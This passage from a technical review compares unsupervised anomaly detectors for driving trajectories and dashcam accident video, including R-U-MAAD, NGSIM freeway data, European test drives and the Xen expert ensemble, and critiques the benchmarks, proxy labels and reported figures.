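| Constant velocity | One car | 0.723 | 0.472 |
| Straight line between end points | One car | 0.731 | 0.505 |
| Reconstruction error | One car | 0.766 | 0.592 |
| Reconstruction error | Neighbours | 0.768 | 0.597 |
| Reconstruction error | Neighbours and map | 0.753 | 0.572 |
| One-class SVM on embeddings | One car | 0.505 | 0.345 |
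| One-class SVM on embeddings | Neighbours | 0.592 | 0.333 |
| One-class SVM on embeddings | Neighbours and map | 0.729 | 0.519 |
| Deep SVDD | One car | 0.693 | 0.514 |
| Deep SVDD | Neighbours | 0.697 | 0.481 |
| Deep SVDD | Neighbours and map | 0.723 | 0.531 |

The AUPR figures are for detecting abnormal steps, which make up about 20% of the test set. Random guessing would give an AUPR of about 0.2 if every step were scored, but the detectors produce no score for the first 15 steps of a sequence. This removes up to 2,400 steps, and most drives presumably begin normally. If all the removed steps were normal, 1,412 of the remaining 4,707 (30%) would be abnormal, so the AUPR from guessing may be closer to 0.3. The one-car SVM, which does no better than chance by AUROC, has an AUPR of 0.345, which fits the higher figure better.

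Even the best model is still too inaccurate to be usable. The lowest FPR95 in the comparison is 75.9%. If abnormal steps are the positives, which seems likely, the detector with that score wrongly flags about three quarters of normal steps when it is set to catch 95% of abnormal ones.

The constant-velocity model also does surprisingly well for one that has learned nothing about driving. Training on more than 200,000 sequences adds less than 0.05 to its AUROC, though it adds about 0.12 to AUPR. The anomalies it catches are probably the violent manoeuvres. A ghost driver who drives straight at a steady speed ends up exactly where the model predicts and gets a score of zero, while a driver who brakes at 3 m/s² for a red light ends up about 3.4 metres short of the prediction after 1.5 seconds and gets a higher score. Wiederer and colleagues likewise conclude that linear models suit only anomalies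 with high acceleration or sharp turns.

### Reconstruction error against embeddings

With the one-car encoder, the SVM fitted on embeddings performs at chance, while reconstruction error reaches an AUROC of 0.766. Wiederer and colleagues interpret this as a sign that anomalies are easier to separate in the output space, where the reconstructed path can be compared with the original, than among the embeddings.

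A plausible explanation is that an encoder trained on smooth driving cannot represent zigzags, so it may produce much the same embedding for a zigzagging car as for one going straight. The decoder would then reconstruct a straight path, and the difference from the real path would reveal the anomaly. An SVM that receives only the embedding could not tell the two cars apart.

The team chose the SVM's settings from 20 combinations using a random 20% of the labelled test data, which they acknowledge gave it a minor supervised advantage. An engineer preparing for unknown behaviour wouldn't have those labels. The one-car SVM still scored at chance, which makes the negative result more convincing, but the advantage inflates the score of the SVM on the map-aware encoder by an unknown amount.

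Still, I would not conclude from this that embeddings are the wrong place to look.

The gap is much smaller with the map-aware encoder, where the SVM scores 0.729 and reconstruction error scores 0.753. That encoder also takes displacements between steps as input, while the other two take positions, so either the map or the input format could explain the better result. The team tried no other detector on the frozen embeddings, so LOF or a nearest-neighbour score might have done better than the SVM.

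The ranking was reversed on MAAD. The neighbour-aware autoencoder reached an AUROC of 0.748 with reconstruction error and 0.863 with a kernel density estimate, which places a small bell curve on every normal embedding and adds the curves up. MAAD is a much simpler dataset, with two cars on one straight road, and its normal data came from the same simulator as its anomalies. These conditions probably favour a density estimate. The results on the two benchmarks suggest that whether it is better to score the embedding or the output depends on the data and the detector.

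### Neighbours and lanes

Giving models both the other cars and the road layout as input brought no advantage, even though most of the staged anomalies involve one or the other. The three reconstruction results lie within 0.015 of one another, and Wiederer and colleagues do not report how much results vary between training runs, so their order means little.

The training task may be the cause. An autoencoder has to reconstruct a path it has been given, and the path contains nearly all the information needed, so training does little to teach the network that cars keep to their side of the road. Wiederer and colleagues suggest that models may need new training objectives to make use of the context.

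Changing the task did help on MAAD. *Structural Attention-Based Recurrent Variational Autoencoder for Highway Vehicle Anomaly Detection* (Chakraborty, Ji and colleagues, 2023) trained a network to predict each car's next position, and gave it the points ahead, to the left and to the right that the car could legally drive to. Lane direction is useful for this task because the input doesn't contain the car's next position. For wrong-way driving, AUROC rose from 0.732 with the density estimate to almost 1. AUPR over all anomalies rose from 0.552 to 0.690.

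The overall AUROC rose only from 0.863 to 0.872 because results got worse in four of the seven classes that Chakraborty and colleagues list. They also chose their settings on 20% of the test data and reported scores on the whole test set. Once a detector knows the legal direction of each lane, a rule that compares it with the car's direction of travel can easily catch wrong-way driving. Their baselines did not include such a rule, so the result shows the value of lane information more clearly than the value of the network.

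### An embedding built around driving behaviour

Another way to improve a weak embedding is to decide in advance what some of its numbers should mean. *Learning Representation for Anomaly Detection of Vehicle Trajectories* (Jiao, Bai and colleagues, 2023) compresses each track and its surroundings into ten numbers. Three represent whether the driver intends to keep straight on or move left or right. One represents aggressiveness, measured by time headway, the time between one car and the next passing the same point. The other six have no preset meaning and can encode any other information the network uses.

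The part of the training objective that gives the first four numbers their meaning is

−Σᵢ gᵢ log zᵢ + (h − ẑ)²,

where gᵢ is 1 for the intention that the track shows and 0 for the other two, zᵢ is the encoder's value for that intention, h is the measured headway and ẑ is the encoder's value for it. All the reference values come from normal tracks, so the method needs no examples of anomalies. Additional networks push each part of the embedding towards a chosen probability distribution, and a decoder rebuilds the track.

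The method reached AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.83 on two versions of Argoverse, against 0.54 to 0.64 for one-class SVMs fitted on tracks or on embeddings from another method. Jiao and colleagues still used reconstruction error as the anomaly score, so this improvement does not necessarily address the poor SVM results on R-U-MAAD. They also did not compare the method with the same autoencoder without the driving semantics, so it is unclear how much the semantics contributed.

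Better evidence comes from a separate experiment in which an ordinary SVM was trained on embeddings of both normal and anomalous tracks. The anomalies were of two types, "lateral" and "random", and the AUROCs below are for detecting the random type.

| Embedding | SVM trained on random anomalies | SVM trained on lateral anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| Features before compression | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Compressed, without driving semantics | 0.86 | 0.58 |
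| Compressed, with driving semantics | 0.85 | 0.81 |

The semantics made a large difference when the SVM had been trained only on the other type of anomaly, but none when it had been trained on the type it was tested on. This suggests that a better-organised embedding helps with unfamiliar anomalies, although the SVM still had labelled anomalies of some kind in its training data, which a detector fitted only on normal data does not have.

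Jiao and colleagues created synthetic anomalies by making small changes to recorded tracks, using an optimisation procedure to find the changes that most mislead a path-prediction model. A lateral anomaly shifts the prediction sideways by more than 1.5 metres, and a random one causes an average error of more than 5 metres. The altered tracks look almost the same as the originals to a person. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes such changes as preferable to manual editing because they keep the traffic scene physically plausible. The altered tracks are a sensible test of resistance to attack, but they barely resemble the tracks of a ghost driver or a tailgater, and good results on them don't carry over to R-U-MAAD.

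### Traffic that cannot react

In R-U-MAAD, the surrounding cars follow their recorded paths whatever the simulated car does. Wiederer and colleagues justify this by assuming that the abnormal driving happens before anyone nearby can respond. This assumption is reasonable for a sudden swerve. An abnormal drive contains about 1.8 seconds of abnormal steps on average, so nearby drivers often have little time to respond.

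The assumption fits other classes less well. A driver obstructs the car behind by making it slow down, but in the replay that car continues at its recorded speed. Tailgating may also make the driver in front react. A detector that used such reactions as clues would gain no advantage from them in this test.

*Detecting Socially Abnormal Highway Driving Behaviors via Recurrent Graph Attention Networks* (2023) used simulated highway traffic in which following cars brake abruptly behind a slow or stalled one. Even simple models, such as one that assumes constant velocity, could detect that braking, so recognising an abnormal scene was easier than identifying the car responsible. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) describes a dataset of simulated traffic with automatic labels for behaviour such as abnormal stopping, leaving the road and wrong-way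 driving. The simulation itself produces this behaviour, without a person controlling the car from a keyboard. The dataset is meant to improve traffic simulation, but a similar one could supply test cases for anomaly detectors.

### Anomalies that somebody thought of

The person at the keyboard followed a script, so R-U-MAAD contains the kinds of bad driving that its designers had in mind. Detection performance varies widely between these kinds. On MAAD, the constant-velocity model has an AUROC of 0.969 for skidding and 0.632 for wrong-way driving, so staging more skids and fewer wrong-way drivers would have raised its overall score. In the simulated highway test, the neighbour-aware autoencoder's results varied even more. Of the 100 cars it ranked as most suspicious, 83 were true anomalies when the task was to find speeding cars, but none were when the task was to find stalled cars.

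The small test set adds to the problem. Its 1,412 abnormal time steps come from only 80 drives across 13 classes. Neighbouring steps share 15 of their 16 positions, so there are far fewer than 1,412 independent cases.

R-U-MAAD does not seem to be widely used, and later papers that report scores on it are hard to find. One reason may be that Wiederer and colleagues release the test set only on request by e-mail and for non-commercial use. *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026), which shares two authors with the R-U-MAAD paper, tests a detector on Argoverse without the staged drives. In separate experiments, it removes left turns, right turns or all tracks with a top speed above the median from the training data, then treats the removed behaviour as the anomaly.

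This avoids both the keyboard and the frozen traffic, because every test track is a real recording. But the "anomalies" are now everyday driving that the detector has not seen, and a detector that flags unfamiliar left turns may not flag a ghost driver.

One-class detectors fitted on embeddings again did poorly, with AUROCs between 0.528 and 0.708. De Vita and colleagues reached 0.703 to 0.792 with a different score. They train a decoder to forecast the second half of an observed track from the first half, and then compute

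s = ‖∇ₕL‖,

where L is the forecasting loss and h is the input to the decoder's last layer. The score measures how sharply the loss responds to small changes in h. On a second dataset, where the unfamiliar data came from new cities and weather, this gradient reached an AUROC of about 0.71 while the forecasting loss itself was at 0.51. So an error measured in the output space can fail as badly as the SVM did on R-U-MAAD.

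De Vita and colleagues found the Argoverse results unstable across repeated runs. The removed manoeuvres often produced smaller gradients than normal driving, the opposite of what the method predicts. They suspect that training failed to converge after they removed so much data. If anomalies produce small gradients on one dataset and large ones on another, an engineer needs examples of anomalies to know whether a low or high score indicates one.

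## Unlabelled traffic recordings checked against rules for danger

A staged test contains only the kinds of bad driving its designers thought of. To find other kinds, researchers can search ordinary traffic recordings for unusual behaviour and then check whether it is dangerous. Lyu, Fu and Bayen (2026), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction via Transformer-Based Models*, did this with freeway traffic in Los Angeles, and Le and colleagues with their 100 hours of European test drives. Neither team had recordings it knew to be normal, so both assumed that most of the data was normal and fitted their detectors on recordings that also contained the anomalies they were looking for.

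### Rules that stand in for crashes

Crashes are too rare to serve as labels in most recordings, so traffic engineers use surrogate safety measures, which estimate how close road users came to colliding. *HERMES* (2026), a study of conflicts at signalised junctions, describes several. Time to collision (TTC) is the time left before two road users collide if both keep their path and speed. Post-encroachment time is the interval between one road user leaving a point and another arriving there. The deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC) is the gentlest braking that would prevent a collision. For a car following another in the same lane,

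TTC = gap / closing speed, and DRAC = (closing speed)² / (2 × gap).

A car 12 metres behind another and 8 m/s faster has a time to collision (TTC) of 1.5 seconds and would have to brake at about 2.7 m/s² to avoid hitting it. A car 2 metres behind another at the same speed has an infinite TTC, although most people would call that dangerous.

Applying a threshold to such a measure gives a proxy label, for example by counting every scene with a TTC below 1.5 seconds as dangerous. The choice of threshold is partly convention. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025), a paper on crash prediction, reports no consensus on which TTC values signify danger, except very low ones, and notes that many events below 1.5 seconds end safely. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026), which examines hard braking as an indicator of crash risk, treats a surrogate as valid if it leads to the same conclusions as crash data. Neither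 Lyu and colleagues nor Le and colleagues had crash data for such a comparison.

### Prediction errors on a Los Angeles freeway

Lyu and colleagues used the US-101 recordings from NGSIM (Next Generation Simulation), a US government project that filmed traffic from tall buildings in 2005 and 2006. The recordings give each vehicle's position and speed ten times a second along 640 metres of freeway. The method has five steps.

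1. Cut the recordings into five-second scenes, each with one central car and up to six neighbours. This gave 28,982 scenes.
2. Train a Transformer, a type of neural network, to predict the second half of a scene from the first.
3. For every car and time step, add the position error in metres to half the speed error in m/s.
4. Reduce these errors to one number per scene, such as the largest or the average.
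5. Pass that number to an Isolation Forest, which scores a case by how few random cuts separate it from the rest, and flag a chosen share of scenes.

The Isolation Forest is nearly redundant here because each scene has only one number, its error, so an engineer could sort the scenes by error and take the top 15%. The forest may even do slightly worse, because the smallest errors also lie at an edge of the data and are easier to isolate than those in the middle.

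To see whether high scores went with danger, the team calculated rank correlations between the scores and five measures from the same scenes. A value of 1 means the two rankings match perfectly, and −1 means they are exact opposites.

| Measure | Scene score from largest error | Scene score from average error |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh closing ratio | 0.312 | 0.088 |
| Variability of relative speed | 0.298 | 0.194 |
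| Lateral excursion | 0.139 | 0.156 |
| Smallest gap ahead or behind | −0.162 | −0.120 |
| Minimum TTC | −0.235 | −0.085 |

The correlations have the expected signs, since a smaller gap or TTC should go with a higher score, but they are weak. Even in the strongest, 0.312, one ranking accounts for only about 10% of the variation in the other. The team also chose the largest error as its scene score partly because it correlated best with these measures, which slightly inflates the figures.

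Some correlation would appear even if the score had nothing to do with danger. A car that keeps changing speed is hard to predict, so its prediction error and relative speed will both vary more, even when no one is at risk. A steady approach to the car in front is easy to predict, so it can have a very small prediction error despite a low time to collision.

With the share set at 15%, the monitor flagged 2,832 scenes. Lyu and colleagues compared these with two simpler methods: a rule that flags any scene with a minimum TTC below 1.5 seconds, and an Isolation Forest on four physical quantities (minimum TTC, minimum distance, largest speed difference and largest acceleration).

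| Scenes flagged by the prediction-error method | Number |
|---|---|
| Also flagged by both simpler methods | 1,713 |
| Also flagged by the physical Isolation Forest only | 512 |
| Also flagged by the TTC rule only | 219 |
| Flagged by neither | 388 |

Lyu and colleagues present the 388 scenes as subtler risks that the other methods missed. In the one they illustrate, a car drifts sideways and the car behind brakes abruptly, but the TTC never falls below the threshold. That seems like something an engineer would want to know about, but Lyu and colleagues don't say how many of the other 387 scenes are similar.

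The prediction-error method missed 1,575 of the 3,507 scenes that the TTC rule flagged. If a TTC below 1.5 seconds means danger, the method missed 45% of dangerous scenes. But the rule flags at least one scene in eight, so a TTC that low probably isn't a reliable sign of danger. In that case, agreement with the rule is poor evidence that the method finds danger.

Some of the published figures are hard to reconcile. Flagging 2,832 scenes at a 15% setting implies about 18,900 scored scenes, which matches neither the full set nor any of the stated training, validation and test portions. The average minimum TTC is 1.48 ± 0.24 seconds in flagged scenes and 2.56 ± 0.32 seconds in the others, which would separate the two groups almost perfectly if the ± values described the spread across scenes. They may not, because 1,575 of the unflagged scenes have a TTC below 1.5 seconds, more than three times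 0.32 below their average. Lyu and colleagues do not define the ± values.

### A stability test with a nearly guaranteed result

Lyu and colleagues also tested whether the method ranks scenes consistently. They ran the Isolation Forest with its "contamination" setting, the expected share of anomalies, at 10%, 15% and 20%, and compared the rankings. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, was between 0.97 and 0.99, and the overlap between the top-ranked scenes was between 0.97 and 1.00. They conclude that the setting "affects coverage but not ranking" and that the detection is stable.

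In the most common implementation, the setting cannot affect the ranking. The documentation for scikit-learn's *IsolationForest* states that the software uses contamination "to define the threshold on the scores". The software grows the trees, scores every case, and then calculates an offset so that the chosen share of cases falls on the anomalous side:

decision value = score − offset.

Subtracting the same number from every score leaves their order unchanged. For example, subtracting an offset of −0.55 changes scores of −0.70, −0.55 and −0.45 to −0.15, 0 and 0.10. The first case is still the most anomalous, since lower scores are more anomalous in scikit-learn. With identical trees, τ would be exactly 1 at any pair of settings.

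The small departures from 1 could arise because each run grows new random trees unless the user fixes the random seed. This is an inference, since Lyu and colleagues do not name their software, but it fits the numbers. If so, the test measured how much the ranking depends on the random cuts, which should be very little with one number per scene.

A more informative test would be to retrain the Transformer from different starting weights, or on different parts of the recordings, and check whether the same scenes still rank highest. The encoder that Fertig and colleagues trained on nuScenes gave noticeably different detection rates across training runs, so the ranking here may also change with retraining.

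### Tracking errors that resemble bad driving

A large prediction error can mean that a driver did something unexpected or that the recording is wrong. NGSIM has a reputation for recording errors. Coifman and Li (2017), in *A critical evaluation of the Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) vehicle trajectory dataset*, concluded that no amount of cleaning could correct the errors in the published tracks. Lyu and colleagues cite this paper as their reference for the dataset. *The highD Dataset* (2018), which introduced a competing set of recordings, mentions false collisions and physically illogical speeds in the raw NGSIM tracks.

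*Using Empirical Trajectory Data to Design Connected Autonomous Vehicle Controllers* (2020) found that more than 11% of the reported accelerations in 15 minutes of the US-101 recordings exceeded 3 m/s² in magnitude. One example car switched between hard acceleration and hard braking several times a second. The paper attributes this to data processing, because real drivers don't behave like that. Lyu and colleagues present a similar pattern, "dense high-frequency oscillations" in a car's acceleration, as their example of unstable car-following. They interpret it as a driver constantly adjusting throttle and brake, but it could just as well be noise.

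Their filter removes a scene if a vehicle jumps more than ten metres between frames or stands still throughout. At ten frames a second, a ten-metre jump means a speed of 360 km/h, so the filter catches only the largest jumps. A tracking error that passes the filter can raise both the prediction error and the danger measures, since both come from the same tracks. This would produce some of the correlation in the table without any danger on the road.

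Coifman and Li (2024), in *Partial trajectory method to align and validate successive video cameras*, found false speeds and accelerations at all six boundaries between neighbouring camera views in NGSIM's recordings of another freeway, I-80. The US-101 site used eight cameras, so it has seven boundaries. If the flagged scenes cluster at seven fixed places along the road, many of them are probably camera artefacts.

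### A Deep Isolation Forest on European test drives

Le and colleagues used recordings from a test vehicle's own systems. They cut them into six-second windows, with a new window starting every three seconds, and summarised each window with seven features:

- the relative speed range, which is the highest speed minus the lowest, divided by the highest;
- whether rain, sun glare and camera blur were severe (three features);
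- whether the road was dry, wet or snow-covered;
- lane-keeping quality, in three grades;
- a collision-risk value that rises as the TTC falls and as the other vehicle gets closer to the car's own path.

The relative speed range is 0.67 for braking from 30 to 10 km/h and 0.1 for braking from 200 to 180 km/h, although speed drops by 20 km/h in both cases. Using this measure builds a judgement about what should count as unusual into the data before any detector processes it.

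An ordinary Isolation Forest cuts the data along one feature at a time, which makes some anomalies hard to isolate. If normal cases form a ring, for example, a case in the empty middle has ordinary values on both axes, so the forest needs many cuts to separate it. A Deep Isolation Forest first passes the data through untrained neural networks with random weights. *Deep Isolation Forest for Anomaly Detection* (2022) explains that each new feature mixes several of the original ones, so a straight cut in the new space can correspond to a curved cut in the old one. Some of the random networks may make the case in the middle easy to isolate. Le and colleagues used 50 networks, each producing 20 numbers, with six trees per network.

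The researchers wrote rules to assign proxy labels, which picked out 550 windows, about 2% of the dataset. Some rules flag a risky event, such as poor lane keeping in severe rain. Others flag contradictory signals, such as severe rain on a dry road, which suggests a sensor fault more than a hazard. They then counted how many of the 100 highest-scoring windows carried a proxy label.

| Windows | With a proxy label | Without |
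|---|---|---|
| Top 100, Deep Isolation Forest | 84 | 16 |
| Top 100, ordinary Isolation Forest | 65 | 35 |
| 100 random windows | 12 | 88 |

The first result, 84%, is the share of the top 100 that carry a proxy label. Le and colleagues describe it as the share of proxy anomalies detected, but the top 100 contain about 15% of the 550 proxy anomalies and could have contained at most 18%.

The 12 labelled windows in the random sample of 100 are also odd. If 2% of windows carry a label, the sample should include about two, and the probability of getting 12 or more is roughly one in a million. Perhaps the sample was not random or the labels were more common than stated. Le and colleagues do not explain the difference, which affects how good the result is. 84 is 42 times the number expected by chance if that number is two, but only seven times if it is 12.

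### Rules that use the detector's own inputs

The main weakness of this test is that it is circular. Le and colleagues state that they defined the rules "based on the extracted features", and every example rule they list uses features that the detector also receives. The rules pick out extreme values and unusual combinations, which an Isolation Forest is designed to score highly. A high overlap therefore shows that the detector finds these in the seven features, and the overlap would be about as high if none of the 550 windows were dangerous.

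The comparison between the two forests is somewhat informative. The deep forest found more of the windows that the rules label, which was expected from its design, since many of the rules involve combinations. But running the rules directly finds all 550 of those windows.

The detector could have found something new only in the 16 unlabelled windows in the top 100, and the test counts those as normal. Le and colleagues also reviewed video frames from the most anomalous windows by hand. They show three examples, including one in which a car changed lanes abruptly without signalling and forced the test vehicle to brake. None of the seven features records turn signals, so the reviewers could learn about the missing signal from the video but not from the detector or the rules. They do not report how many windows they reviewed or how many of those were hazardous.

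### Anomalies hidden in the fitting data

Fitting a detector on unchecked recordings also affects what it can find. Patra and Ben Taieb (2025), in *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination*, describe such data as a mixture. If a share ε of the cases are anomalies, the detector learns the density

f(x) = (1 − ε) f₊(x) + ε f₋(x),

where f₊ is the density of normal cases and f₋ that of anomalies. Anomalies scattered thinly over many regions hardly change f. Anomalies that resemble one another can change it a lot.

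Suppose 2% of scenes show tailgating and all lie in a small region where the anomalous density f₋ is 10 and the normal density f₊ is 0.01. The fitted density there is 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 10, or about 0.21. A rare but harmless manoeuvre with a normal density of 0.1 and no anomalies nearby has a fitted density of 0.98 × 0.1, or 0.098. The detector will therefore rate the harmless manoeuvre as more anomalous than the tailgating, whereas a detector fitted on clean data would do the opposite.

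Experiments outside driving confirm that anomalies hidden in the training data can make detectors worse. *IMPACT* (2026), a study of time series, added some of the test anomalies to the training data at rates from 2% to 10%. As the rate rose, methods that treated the unlabelled data as normal got steadily worse and missed more anomalies that resembled the hidden ones. *Kurtosis-Guided Denoising Score Matching for Tabular Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports that contamination hurt every detector based on density scores or reconstruction in a benchmark of 57 datasets.

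Isolation Forests are partly protected from anomalies in their training data because each tree uses only a small sample. Le and colleagues used 256 windows per tree, so each tree contains about five of the proxy anomalies on average, too few to form a dense group. The Transformer lacks this protection because it can learn to predict any kind of driving that occurs often enough in its training scenes.

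Many remedies filter out suspicious cases before or during training, but Patra and Ben Taieb point out that these usually require the share of anomalies, which nobody knows. Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026), in *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, avoid this by tracking how well a network reconstructs each case early in training and removing those in sparse regions. In driving data, this could also remove rare but harmless manoeuvres, which would then raise false alarms. Patra and Ben Taieb leave the fitted detector alone and add outside evidence to its score,

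new normality score = old normality score + T(x)/β,

where T(x) is higher for cases that seem normal on other grounds and β sets how little that evidence counts. For traffic, the obvious evidence would be a measure such as TTC, which would bring back the rules that the detector was meant to improve on.

### Agreement and disagreement with the rules

Both studies face the same problem. If a detector flags the same scenes as the rules, an engineer could use the rules instead, which need less computation and are easier to explain. If it flags different scenes, the engineer can't use the rules to tell whether the extra ones are dangerous. Partial agreement, which Lyu and colleagues found, is also hard to interpret, because the score might measure danger, including risks that the rules miss, or it might measure erratic motion, which is only sometimes dangerous.

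Lyu and colleagues reply that moderate agreement is expected, because most rules consider only two vehicles and cannot represent sideways movement or interactions among several vehicles. They add that their scores measure deviation from learned behaviour and are not definitive risk labels. Both points are reasonable, but the first would explain away almost any correlation. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may miss subtle anomalies and favour certain features, and they propose more sophisticated rules. Such rules would test the detector better, but they would also leave less for it to add.

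One solution is to compare both kinds of score with recorded crashes. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, cite the freeway study and object that unusual and dangerous driving are not always the same. They tested several measures on two American collections of crashes, near-crashes and ordinary driving. Their main metric averages the false-alarm rate over all thresholds that catch at least 90% of dangerous events. For a two-dimensional version of TTC, that average was about 20% on the first collection and 48% on the second. Weak agreement with TTC is therefore not strong evidence against a detector.

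A measure fitted on ordinary driving, from *Learning Collision Risk from Naturalistic Driving with Generalised Surrogate Safety Measures* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2025), did better, with averages of about 17% and 24%. It learns how much space drivers usually leave in a given situation and raises the score only when the gap is unusually small. This suggests that normal data can be enough to find danger if the designers decide in advance which direction of deviation from normal is dangerous. The prediction error used by Lyu and colleagues does not distinguish between directions, so a driver who brakes earlier than expected can raise it as much as one who brakes too late.

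### What human review could settle

Where there is no crash data, people can watch the scenes instead. Traffic researchers have long combined trained observers with measured indicators, as *Method for Comparison of Surrogate Safety Measures in Multi-Vehicle Scenarios* (2023) describes. This would take little time here, because the 388 scenes that only the prediction-error method flagged total 32 minutes of traffic, and the top 100 windows in the European data total ten minutes. NGSIM's original release included the raw video and a version with boxes drawn around the tracked vehicles, so a reviewer could also check whether a box had slipped off its car.

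The reviewers would need to see the flagged scenes mixed with random unflagged scenes and scenes that only the TTC rule flagged, without being told which is which. If they judged, say, 30% of the 388 scenes dangerous and 2% of the random ones, the detector would be finding risks that the simpler methods miss. If most of the 388 were tracking errors, the detector might still be useful for cleaning data, but not for finding dangerous driving.

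Estimating the number of dangerous scenes that all the methods miss would take much longer. If one unflagged scene in a thousand is dangerous, reviewers would have to watch about 14 hours of five-second scenes to find ten. They also cannot tell from the video whether an automated vehicle would have handled a scene badly, since a scene can be new or dangerous without causing the driving system to fail.

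## Dashcam videos of real accidents

Recorded accidents avoid the main weakness of the tests on unlabelled traffic, which need a rule such as a short time to collision to identify danger. *An Expert Ensemble for Detecting Anomalous Scenes, Interactions, and Behaviors*, by Tianchen Ji, Neeloy Chakraborty and colleagues, introduces Xen (from "expert ensemble"), which learns from accident-free dashcam video and gives every frame of an accident video an anomaly score. Like detectors fitted on stored embeddings, Xen trains only on normal data, but it uses reconstruction and prediction errors to compute its scores.

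### The accident videos

The videos come from DoTA (Detection of Traffic Anomaly), a dataset that Yao, Wang and colleagues built from YouTube footage and described in *When, Where, and What?* (2020). They collected more than 6,000 dashcam clips, dropped those in which the accident was not visible or the camera fell off the windscreen, and kept 4,677. Three annotators labelled each video, and the team averaged their start and end times for the anomaly. The anomaly starts when the accident becomes inevitable and ends when everything involved has left the picture or stopped moving. There are nine types of accident, each split by whether the filming car is involved.

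Ji and colleagues trained Xen on the frames before the anomaly in 3,275 videos and tested it on 1,490 others, including 88 that they labelled themselves. The normal data therefore comes from the moments before crashes, so if a driver was already going too fast or following too closely, Xen learned that as normal.

The normal and anomalous frames come from the same videos, so a detector can't do well just by recognising a particular camera or city. *Asleep at the Wheel* (Pavuluri, Karkhanis and Mushtaque, 2026) shows how much this matters, using the prediction error of a JEPA video model to find clips worth human review. When most of the review-worthy clips came from different datasets than the routine ones, average precision (a close relative of AUPR) was 0.89, against 0.50 for guessing. When all clips came from nuScenes, the same model reached only 0.29, against 0.24 for guessing.

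### Three detectors for three kinds of accident

Ji and colleagues sort accidents by whether they involve the filming car, other road users, or the surroundings, such as a guardrail or a slippery road. They assign a detector to each combination.

| Involved in the accident | Example | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Filming car, with another road user or the surroundings | The car skids off a wet road | Scene |
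| Two other road users | Two cars ahead collide | Interaction |
| One other road user and the surroundings | A car ahead hits a guardrail | Behaviour |

The scene detector scores each frame as a whole. One part predicts the next frame from the previous four and measures the error, which is large if, for example, a side impact spins the car. But if the car slides slowly into the one in front, each frame is still easy to predict. Another part therefore reconstructs the scene's motion and depth, so that a vehicle much closer than usual stands out. The team left colours out of this part because an unusually painted car could cause a false alarm. On its own, this part has an AUROC of 0.641, compared with 0.587 for an older method that reconstructs colour images.

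Frame-level scores can miss small or distant events. If a crash fills 1% of the frame and makes the error there ten times larger, the frame's average error rises by only 9%. The interaction and behaviour detectors work at object level instead, using boxes that other software draws around each road user.

The interaction detector takes the bounding boxes of two road users over three frames, compresses them to four numbers and reconstructs the boxes from those numbers. Two cars closing in on each other without braking should produce a large reconstruction error. The number of pairs grows quickly in dense traffic, so the detector processes at most the 20 closest pairs.

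The behaviour detector predicts where each road user will be in each of the next ten frames, or one second. For each frame, it therefore has up to ten predictions made at different times, and the anomaly score is their standard deviation. Predictions made before a collision usually differ from those made after it. This method comes from *Unsupervised Traffic Accident Detection in First-Person Videos* (2019). Ji and colleagues added a correction for the height of each road user's bounding box, since the same difference in pixels matters more for a distant car than for a near one. This raised the detector's AUROC from 0.667 to 0.684.

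Object-level detection can also miss accidents. For example, if the filming car hits a roadblock on an empty road, there may be no other road user to score.

### Combining the scores with a Kalman filter

The scene detector supplies two scores and the other detectors one each. Xen first puts all four on a common scale by subtracting each score's mean on the training frames and dividing by its standard deviation. It then passes them to a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy readings. The filter treats each score yₜ as a noisy reading of an underlying anomaly level xₜ:

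xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + wₜ, and yₜ = xₜ + vₜ,

where wₜ is the random change in the level and vₜ is the error in the reading. For each new frame, the filter updates its estimate by

new estimate = old estimate + K × (reading − old estimate).

The gain K depends on how noisy the readings are compared with the changes in the level. Ji and colleagues chose variances of 0.1 for the changes and 1 for the readings, so K settles at about 0.27. If a score jumps from 0 to 4 and stays there, the estimate rises to about 1.1, 1.9 and 2.4 over the next three frames. This damps single-frame flickers but also slows the response to real accidents.

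The final score estimates the average of the four levels, so it can stay low when only one detector responds to an anomaly. For example, scores of 4, 0, 0 and 0 average to 1. Xen's alarm threshold is also the average of the four individual thresholds. If each of those were 2, one score would have to reach 8 to raise the alarm while the others stayed at 0. Using the highest score instead would avoid this problem but would probably cause more false alarms.

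### Which detector catches what

The table compares Xen with AnoPred, a frame-level method that predicts the next frame; FOL, the 2019 object-level method that predicts boxes; and a combination of the two. All figures are AUROCs over individual frames.

| Method | All accidents | Filming car involved | Only others involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnoPred | 0.679 | 0.730 | 0.608 |
| FOL | 0.650 | 0.648 | 0.656 |
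| FOL-Ensemble | 0.684 | 0.734 | 0.613 |
| Xen, scene detector only | 0.691 | 0.744 | 0.620 |
| Xen, scene and interaction | 0.725 | 0.760 | 0.677 |
| Xen, all three | 0.744 | 0.773 | 0.706 |

Each detector improves the results, and the object-level ones help most with accidents that don't involve the car carrying the camera. Ji and colleagues also report 0.751 for a version that runs the filter from the first frame, before all detectors have enough frames to work with, and fills in the missing scores with values typical of normal driving. This helps because the videos usually open with normal driving, so the lower figure is a fairer measure. The team expects the gain to shrink in longer videos.

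Results for individual accident types vary more widely.

| Accident | AnoPred | FOL | Xen without behaviour detector | Xen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filming car hits an obstacle | 0.784 | 0.544 | 0.795 | 0.800 |
| Filming car leaves the road | 0.720 | 0.441 | 0.748 | 0.741 |
| Another vehicle hits a pedestrian | 0.642 | 0.748 | 0.737 | 0.771 |
| Another vehicle leaves the road | 0.590 | 0.648 | 0.666 | 0.723 |
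| Another vehicle hits an obstacle | 0.579 | 0.573 | 0.600 | 0.602 |
| Other vehicles collide sideways | 0.596 | 0.628 | 0.650 | 0.668 |

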